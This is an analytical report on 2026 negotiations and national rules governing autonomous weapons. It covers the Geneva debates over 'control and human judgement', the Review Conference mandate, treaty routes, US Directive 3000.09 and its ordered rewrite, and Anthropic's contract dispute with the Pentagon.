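Delegations also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The chair had proposed an introductory sentence that, in Norway's words, "neither states that the elements are mandatory nor that they are optional". Israel wanted it to make clear that the measures were only practical tools, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary and said they were already modest, since none set a maximum area or time. Pakistan would have preferred a mandatory list but was willing to keep the chair's sentence so that states would not pick and choose among the measures. Norway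 considered the sentence clever. Because it is ambiguous, a government that skips a measure and a government that accuses it of breaking the rules could both cite it.

The wording on legal reviews seems to have become stronger. In December 2025, the text was that states "should" conduct them. By the last evening, Turkey counted the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must", although it added that each state would review weapons only in line with its own obligations.

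### How "control" lost its "human"

Delegations could dispute three parts of the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the chair was proposing "control and human judgement", with a separate paragraph on context. That paragraph referred to "the operational context" and to the weapon's characteristics and capabilities, which are nearly the same factors as in the 2019 principle.

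The change of order answered a question that the chair had put to delegations in May 2025. Varella reports that the chair asked whether people must always control a weapon directly while it selects and engages a target, or can sometimes control it indirectly, before it starts to do so. Most delegations in the September debate accepted indirect control but disagreed about whether the old phrase allowed it.

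Israel thought that reading "human judgement and control" as a single concept encouraged people to think of continuous human control over a running system. Britain had a different reason, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army uses, since others are built into the weapon or its surroundings. A geographical limit in the software, for example, works even when nobody is monitoring it. For Britain, the part that must remain human is the judgement about what the law requires.

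Pakistan replied that every control measure comes from a person, because people set the area, time limit and target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. It warned that if the text attaches "human" only to "judgement", readers may conclude that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch had the same concern and urged delegates to link "human" to both "judgement" and "control". Pakistan also wanted "judgement" to come first, because people have to decide what the law requires before they can apply controls to carry out that decision.

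Britain's observation about software limits is correct, but it doesn't require dropping the adjective "human". A person set the limit, so one can call it human control exercised in advance. Greece accepted the new order because the draft stated elsewhere that humans exercise the control. Norway was very sceptical because it already regarded the phrase "human judgement and control" as a major concession, but it was willing to consider the change if the surrounding paragraphs preserved what it meant by human control.

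The surrounding paragraphs caused more disagreement than the word order. The chair had proposed that humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan pointed out that a commander could then meet the requirement by predicting the effects in good faith, even if no one could influence the weapon afterwards. Norway added that a judgement made before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the law requires constant care and circumstances change.

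Ireland proposed alternative wording under which humans must also remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore considered this impossible for air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody can intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the wording did not demand constant control, but meant that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one.

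Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition at noon after carefully checking the area, and a ceasefire begins at two o'clock. The chair's wording might require only the check at noon, while Ireland's would require the commander to have a way to recall or disable the munition at two. Singapore's missile defences would rarely face this problem, because each engagement is over in seconds and the crew can turn off the automatic mode between attacks. Singapore's objection is therefore a better argument for exempting short defensive engagements than for rejecting the principle for every weapon.

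### The last day

On the afternoon of Thursday 3 September, the Group seemed close to agreement. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the chair's latest draft as it stood, and France could live with it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for going further and warned against more deletions. Russia called it a step in the right direction that still needed work. The United States praised the text's balance and said its own remaining concerns were technical, mostly about stating the law accurately for countries that belong to different treaties.

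On Friday, diplomats told Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put the result in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). That evening the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting continue past its deadline, and the Group adopted the report during the night.

*The Washington Post* described the final day on 26 September, citing three people familiar with the closed talks and documents it had reviewed. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the article, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text after the cameras were off and campaigners had left the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. The *Post* reported that they removed three things:

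- a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a provision on ethical considerations
- a provision that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the deletions to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". It also reports the removal of explainability and traceability, which the July draft had required alongside predictability and reliability. Neither the American nor the Russian government answered the *Post*'s questions. Austria, which took part in the talks, later confirmed that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them. The evidence that both countries pressed for deletions is fairly good, but there is no public record of which country demanded which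 deletion.

The stated reason for removing "predictable" and "reliable" was that some delegations did not regard them as agreed legal terms with a shared meaning. The chair had acknowledged this objection to certain terms in the draft on Thursday, but had kept them and added explanations because many other delegations cared about them. Two provisions now partly serve the same purpose as the removed words. The ban on using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit appears to have survived, since Turkey still listed the paragraph containing it on the last evening. The chair's summary of the adopted report also mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

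However, a weapon can be well understood and still be unreliable. A manufacturer might fully document that a munition mistakes one delivery van in ten for a military vehicle. Its users could lawfully use it only where there were no vans. The deleted requirement would have pushed designers to fix the munition before any commander had to decide where to use it.

The human review of targets is harder to assess because the *Post* describes it more broadly than the December 2025 draft did. That draft did not expressly require anyone to check each target before a strike. The closest provision was the human assessment of legal obligations in the measure on the chain of command. A person could arguably have made that assessment before launch, for a whole type of target. Unless a later draft went further, the deletion removed a useful reference to human legal assessment, but not a rule that a person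 must approve every target. It also left in place the existing legal duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

Accounts also differ about which body of law the text refers to. The July draft required compliance with "applicable international law, in particular IHL", meaning international humanitarian law. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text narrowed this to humanitarian law alone. Israel had asked for this change. But when the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he said the text required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". His wording matches an American compromise proposal, which Britain supported because similar words appear in the preamble of the Convention.

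Norway thought the chair's wording was broader than humanitarian law because it would include human rights law to the extent that this applies during a war. Pakistan feared that any such limit would leave out obligations that arise before an attack, as well as the rules on state responsibility. The compromise also does little to address police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, which worries the ICRC. Human Rights Watch is therefore right that the reference became narrower, but by the chair's account it exaggerates the change.

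### What Turkey agreed to

Before the adoption, Turkey read out a long statement interpreting the text, which the chair promised to publish on the Convention's website. Turkey said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. It opposed using the Group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It also did not want the report read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

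Turkey reads "control and human judgement" as setting no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not demanding constant direct control at every phase. The second point is uncontroversial, because Norway and Ireland had offered to write nearly the same thing into the text. The first could leave the requirement with no effect of its own. In the earlier example, an army's unwatched weapon destroys only tanks for a week. If the phrase adds nothing to the other rules, Turkey can say that the army complied. Under Norway's view, compliance would also depend on whether the commander could have acted on a new judgement if civilians had arrived on the third day.

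Turkey's statement does not change the text for the other 127 states, and because the report is not a treaty, there is no formal procedure for reservations or objections. But Turkey can cite the statement in later negotiations if anyone claims that it has already accepted a duty of human control. Other governments hold similar views. Israel, for example, said during the debate that judgement and control are possible means of complying with the law rather than a separate rule.

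Even the ICRC told delegates that it was not proposing a new standard, so it and Turkey can both accept that the phrase adds none. But in the ICRC's view, existing law already requires humans to control a weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon directly. It concludes that someone must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what the weapon does.

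## How the United Nations forums decide, and what they decided in 2026

The Group of Experts left the next step to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Most governments there wanted to begin negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. After a session that ran until almost 5 a.m. on Saturday, they settled for a two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

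### What a single objection can do

The Convention's parties decide by consensus. A chair circulates a draft, delegations propose changes, and disputed words go into square brackets. The chair tries new wording until the brackets can come off, then asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, the meeting has adopted the text. A government can stay silent without approving of the text and then put its own reading on record, as Turkey did in September. But if one delegation objects, there is no decision, even if the other 127 parties support the text.

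The same procedure applies to the agenda and the rules of the meeting, so a government can stop a conference before it discusses its subject. Russia has used this power in a long dispute over observers such as campaign groups. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that in November 2024 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted what observers could do, so the parties met informally. The 2025 annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the dispute returned on the first day of the Review Conference, when Russia blocked the agenda. Delegates did the decisive drafting later that week in closed meetings.

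An objector's bargaining power depends on what happens if the meeting decides nothing. The Group's mandate ended in 2026, so its talks would have stopped without a new one. Governments that wanted new rules had the most to lose, while a government satisfied with existing law could let the mandate expire. The majority therefore had reason to accept almost any text it preferred to no talks at all.

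Russia also had a reason to avoid a complete failure in Geneva, which might have sent the subject to a forum where it has no veto, such as the General Assembly. That may be why it accepted a new mandate at all. In September it told delegates that discussing these weapons in another forum would be "counterproductive", according to a United Nations transcript.

By preventing a protocol, Russia avoids an official standard by which other governments, courts and arms buyers could judge its weapons. If Russia had let others write a protocol and stayed out, it would not have been bound, because a protocol binds only the states that join it, but the standard would still exist.

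Governments that want strict rules can also block agreement. In 2011 the United States and other large producers supported a draft protocol that would have restricted some cluster munitions. About 50 states opposed it, mainly because it was weaker than a ban many of them had already accepted in a separate treaty, and the conference ended without a protocol.

### The proposals before the conference

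Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal. They wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, and openly favours a treaty, but his are the most detailed public accounts of the drafting.

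Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee responsible for the subject, proposed a slower plan. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that his draft provided for 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. The total of 30 days was five more than the seven states had asked for, and equalled the formal meeting time the Group had needed over three years to agree on non-binding elements.

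In September, Britain, France and Germany supported a new mandate without insisting that it lead to a binding treaty. France said that it could be a mandate to negotiate, but offered to work towards anything that could win consensus. On 22 October, France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article.

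The United States wanted more time and no commitment to binding rules. Its delegate said in September that an instrument would need "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", more sessions each year and subgroups of legal and technical experts. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. Jurist reports that at the conference the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Some of the American questions do need expert work, such as when a modified weapon requires a new legal review. But a government that opposes binding rules also gains from delay, so other delegations could not tell from the request alone whether the United States wanted the time mainly for expert work or mainly to put off binding rules.

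Russia, which asked for the least, wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussions and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. India also preferred further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Supporters of a treaty thought that ten years of discussion were enough. The ICRC's delegate stressed to the September meeting that the Group's old mandate was finished. Panama said that if the parties merely renewed the mandate, they should cut the meetings to five days.

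Norway and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but were willing to combine it with guidelines or political commitments. Such a compromise could ban a few weapons by law and leave technical matters, such as testing methods, to guidance that states can revise more easily. During the conference, negotiators tried a version of this idea and then abandoned it.

### What China means by an autonomous weapon

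China told the September meeting that it supports the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" within the Convention and hopes for a "mutually acceptable mandate". This position sounds closer to that of the treaty's supporters than to Russia's. How much the rules would restrict China depends on which weapons they cover.

In 2018 China said it favoured a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. A position paper it published that year listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, they need no human intervention at any point while carrying out a task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions and targets, and they can learn from their environment and expand their abilities beyond what humans expect. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these characteristics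 "unacceptable" and other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if humans could control and suspend them.

Hardly any existing weapon has all five characteristics. The Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn during its flight, and the Harop's operator can abort the dive, so a ban on China's terms would cover neither. It would mostly prohibit weapons that no sensible commander would want, since a weapon that kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped also endangers the army that launches it.

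China has since accepted the much wider definition in the September report, which does not require that a weapon be impossible to stop, indiscriminate or able to learn. Accepting it commits China to little, however, because the definition only determines which weapons the text is about. In a negotiation, China could still argue that states should ban only its "unacceptable" category. A better test of its position would be whether it supports limits on weapons that armies actually use, such as a maximum operating time for a loitering munition.

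### From a protocol to an instrument

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially supported Schialer's plan and shows how the text weakened over the last two days.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of 23 October | Negotiate | A "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
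| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" | An instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the Convention is already a framework with protocols attached. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal on Friday evening. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. Some delegates suspected a tactic but could not check, and arguments about weapons could not win agreement from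 a diplomat who lacked the authority to give it.

An earlier change, in the draft by Thursday evening, said that a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". The ICRC believes that the law already requires human judgement in each attack, so in its view codifying the law would put that duty in writing. The United States sees control as only one way of complying, so in its view codification might not do so. The two could therefore have agreed to codify the law while still disagreeing about whether it requires human judgement in each attack.

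Løvold says the United States and Russia both weakened the text. The evidence about Russia is stronger, at least for the final hours, because every specific objection he reports from that night came from Russia. Once Russia had rejected the word "negotiate", the United States did not need to object to it.

### What the new mandate is worth

Under the mandate, the Group of Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. According to Jurist, it will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Corriere del Ticino, *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»*, 2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for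 two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

The new mandate makes some progress over the previous one. In 2023 the parties told the Group to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. A speaker in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called that phrase "a carefully crafted formula". The Group is now supposed to write the instrument itself.

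The weaker words do not rule out a treaty. In 2002 the Convention's parties agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. Russia evidently considers the word compatible with binding law. Unlike that resolution, however, the Geneva mandate leaves open whether the goal is a treaty.

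The Group and the parties choosing the legal form must also work by consensus. Any one party can reject a binding protocol in 2028, as Russia rejected negotiations in 2026. Supporters gained two years of drafting and perhaps a better text to use elsewhere, but the text may not become law.

### How large the majority was

Campaigners say most states want a treaty, and the evidence supports them, but the published figures measure different things. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more broadly as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. A government that is only open to negotiating may later oppose the resulting treaty.

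The campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, tracks the statements governments make in meetings, alone or in groups. Its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) used these statements to count the states willing to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft. By early September it had found 76, up from 46 at the end of 2025, and 70 of the 76 were parties to the Convention. Some of the 76 had not explicitly called for a binding instrument. The states had also endorsed drafts from before the final night of deletions, although some, including Brazil and Ireland, still considered the weaker text a sufficient basis.

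The same project lists 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, including states outside the Convention. The count is cumulative, so some of these governments may no longer hold that view. It also grows quickly through group statements, because when the African Group endorses a treaty, the project counts every member, whether or not that member has a delegate who follows the subject.

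Support for a legal instrument is lower among the states that participate most. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the Group's March 2026 session, 13 supported one, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. That is half, compared with roughly two-thirds of all states on the broader count. This may be because countries that develop such weapons have more reason to send experts to argue about details, though the figures do not establish this.

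The 70 parties would also be enough to start negotiations without consensus, if they all agreed to do so. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains how Article 8 of the Convention allows this. A party sends a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the other parties for their views. If a majority agrees, which means 65 of the 128 parties, the Secretary-General must convene a conference open to every state.

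On paper, the supporters already have enough votes to start the conference, but some governments that want to negotiate may be unwilling to override Russia and the United States. Adopting a protocol would also be harder than starting the conference. Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could attend and insist that this gives it a veto again. Panama raised the Article 8 route in September, and states can still use it while the Group works.

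### What the General Assembly can do

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. All of them sit on its disarmament committee, which votes on draft resolutions each autumn before the full Assembly votes on them. Austria has led a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons since 2023.

| Year | Committee vote (for, against, abstaining) | Assembly vote (for, against, abstaining) |
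|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

Løvold reports that 163 states supported the latest resolution in committee on 29 October 2026. The majority has been large from the start and has barely changed. The positions of the major powers matter more. Russia voted against all three earlier resolutions, and China abstained on the first. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against the one in 2025.

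The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the next one set up informal consultations in New York. Voting for these resolutions did not mean voting for a treaty, and at least 33 of the 163 states that voted yes in October are not on the campaign's list of 130 treaty supporters. Some governments may see a resolution as an easy way to show concern.

The Assembly could do more if a majority wanted it to. It can adopt a treaty over the objections of a few states, although it can't make them accept it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. In 2016 the Assembly convened negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted the treaty the following year. The nuclear-armed states stayed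 away, and none has joined.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC have tried to set a deadline for the treaty that the majority supports. In October 2023 they called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, and Austria summarised it the next month as a call to finish "as soon as possible". States will not have met the deadline when Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

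Regional groups have also demanded a treaty. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations in the Belén communiqué in February 2023. The Caribbean Community adopted a declaration that September, and West African states followed with the Freetown communiqué in April 2024. These documents helped small countries coordinate before they reached Geneva, where a delegation of one or two people can hardly follow every paragraph. They also partly explain the campaign's high totals. But no major producer of autonomous weapons signed any of the three, so they show widespread demand for a treaty without making the main military powers more likely to accept one.

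### Lessons from landmines and cluster munitions

States have twice gone outside the Convention to write a stricter treaty. After the disappointing mines protocol of 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel mines, and they signed it in Ottawa 14 months later. Norway began a similar process in 2006, when the Convention's parties would not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. That treaty was ready in 2008. Both groups moved quickly because no opponent of a ban could block the text.

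More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join. But the United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since 1991, and for years its policy nearly matched the treaty's rules everywhere except Korea. The treaty probably contributed to this restraint, but it cannot be the only cause, because the United States had stopped exporting the mines in 1992, before the treaty existed.

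The effect on companies is easier to see with cluster munitions. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. The United States had not joined the treaty banning them, but the treaty had reduced the number of countries that would buy them.

This influence weakened when a major war began. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the cluster munitions treaty, used these weapons after Russia's 2022 invasion. The United States began sending its own to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2024 it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty.

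Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which uses mines and had never accepted the ban, and their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon their likely enemy would use. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so the threat did not force states to withdraw. Still, the departures suggest that if Russia stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the European states that feel most exposed would be the most likely to leave it.

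Some governments that want rules therefore do not want to leave the Convention. Singapore told the September meeting that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant capabilities stayed out. South Africa supported a negotiating mandate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would deepen divisions. Stop Killer Robots considers starting negotiations more important than where they take place, and argues that willing states should go ahead without the others. The history of mines partly supports the campaign's argument, because a treaty can reduce production and use even among states that refuse to sign it. However, the major powers could do without anti-personnel mines fairly easily. If autonomous guidance makes drones several times more likely to hit their targets, as Bondar estimated, an army would lose far more by giving it up.

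The comparison is weaker still for software. A government can blow up a million mines in front of cameras, and if it later leaves the treaty, it needs time to make or buy new ones. An autonomous mode may be a few files on a drone that the army is allowed to own. A member could delete the files, keep the drones, and restore the mode within hours of a war starting. Doctors and deminers can also recognise what a mine does to a leg or a field, but no one can tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

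Parts of the older approach could still work. Buyers can write rules about physical design, such as requiring a reliable way to switch a weapon off, into contracts and test for compliance. If a hundred states insisted on such rules, some manufacturers elsewhere would probably comply to keep those customers, though the largest armies could still order weapons that didn't meet them. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would come closest to the mine treaty. It would cover a recognisable type of weapon whose victims could campaign against it, and armies could keep the systems that shoot down missiles.

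## National rules and how easily they change

A government can write rules for its own forces without other governments' agreement. The United States issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a year before the Convention's parties took up autonomous weapons. The directive is probably the most detailed set of rules on these weapons that any major military power has published. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it.

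### How Directive 3000.09 works

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal order to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses such weapons. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is much the same as the ICRC's and explicitly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

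The 2026 Geneva text draws nearly the same distinction between a specific group of targets and a type of target. Missiles that find their target after launch are harder to classify, because they attack whatever their seeker detects. Their classification depends partly on how crews use them. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker detects only the chosen targets.

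In the United States, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

In the first review, the officials mainly examine designs and plans to check that the weapon will let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for new input. In the second review, they look for evidence such as realistic test results, adequate training, an interface that operators understand and a completed legal review. The weapon needs both reviews again if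 its software, targets or surroundings later change substantially.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, also by firing only at objects
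- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some electronic attacks

If American forces used the systems below, the rules would seem to apply as follows.

| System | Classification | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun defending its ship in automatic mode | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
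| Harpy, which hunts radars by itself | Autonomous | Yes |
| Gun that guards a base and fires at people by itself while an operator watches | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Maven, which proposes targets to people | Not a weapon system | The directive does not apply |

The ICRC would ban the gun that fires at people, whereas the directive only requires senior officials to approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on waivers and does not require the Pentagon to announce them. A waiver removes the senior officials' check that the weapon has been designed for human judgment, though the duty to design it that way remains.

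The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not include approving each strike or watching the weapon while it operates. Designers must reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level, and the directive contains no figure for what is acceptable.

Outsiders can hardly tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. A 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. A Pentagon official asked about this in January 2023 declined to comment on individual weapons. The military may have built nothing that needed a review, or it may have reviewed weapons in secret. Breaking Defense reported that experts and advocates saw the 2023 revision, with its flowchart and new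 advisory group, as more of a help to developers than a restriction. This fits the text, which sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved and bans no type of weapon outright.

The directive is still stricter in some ways than the text agreed in Geneva. American diplomats reportedly helped remove the words "predictable" and "reliable" from that text in September 2026. Yet the Pentagon's own rules require that systems be tested for reliability and use technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The United States evidently accepts such standards when it can decide for itself what they mean and when to waive them.

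### The order to rewrite it

The directive was fairly stable for its first decade, under presidents of both parties. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original in 2012, describes the 2023 version as the first major update.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and respects the chain of command. It does not restate the standard of human judgment or repeal it. It also says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

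The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could lead to a major policy change. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest the Pentagon has published. Until a new text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the revision will weaken the reviews or only update the definitions.

The memorandum immediately rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". That guidance apparently included a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. The president had the authority to make this change without a vote in Congress.

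A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, warned the Pentagon about the danger of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked about friendly fire, civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon had briefed its allies (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The Patriot accidents of 2003 show why allies might want such a briefing, since American testing rules affect anyone who flies near an American battery and allied governments have no vote on them.

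### What Congress might put into law

A law would be harder to rewrite than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that would write the directive's review process into law and keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would give that phrase more content by requiring that:

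- human operators can supervise the weapon and intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms allow people to take manual control
- the system keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets
- the Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- no AI or autonomous system makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

Investigators with access to the records could find some of the evidence missing from the debate about Maven and Minab. The requirement to allow intervention might apply after launch. If so, it would go further than the directive, and a Harpy that its crew cannot recall would be hard to justify.

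The committee's draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so its rules were not meant to slow the technology down. Republicans accepted these rules, which came largely from a Democratic bill. The draft also gave much of the work of checking the weapons to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. If the office lacked the staff to test thoroughly, a legal duty to do so would achieve little.

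The provisions were not yet law in early December. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill. The House released its own the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomous defences against small drones and on operational autonomy for uncrewed ships. The Senate panel's rules on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the bill that both chambers pass and the president signs.

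### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is reorganising itself to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will both buy and use weapons, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can adapt drones quickly. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command to start on 1 October 2027.

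The command needs legislation, and the Senate committee had proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June, but the Pentagon may not wait for Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 30 November that sets a 7 January deadline for nominating a commander. According to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

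The planned speed will be hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09. Engineers working beside a drone unit might change its target-recognition software every week. Each change that goes substantially beyond what officials approved would need two new senior reviews. The Pentagon could approve a broad range of changes in advance, add reviewers, use the waiver, or relax the rule. Only adding reviewers would preserve both the speed and the current amount of checking.

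### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Private companies can also set limits on military AI. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no plans for either excluded use, but they did not want a company to decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

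Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the models' reliability.

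The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as the contract. The war with Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of Maven.

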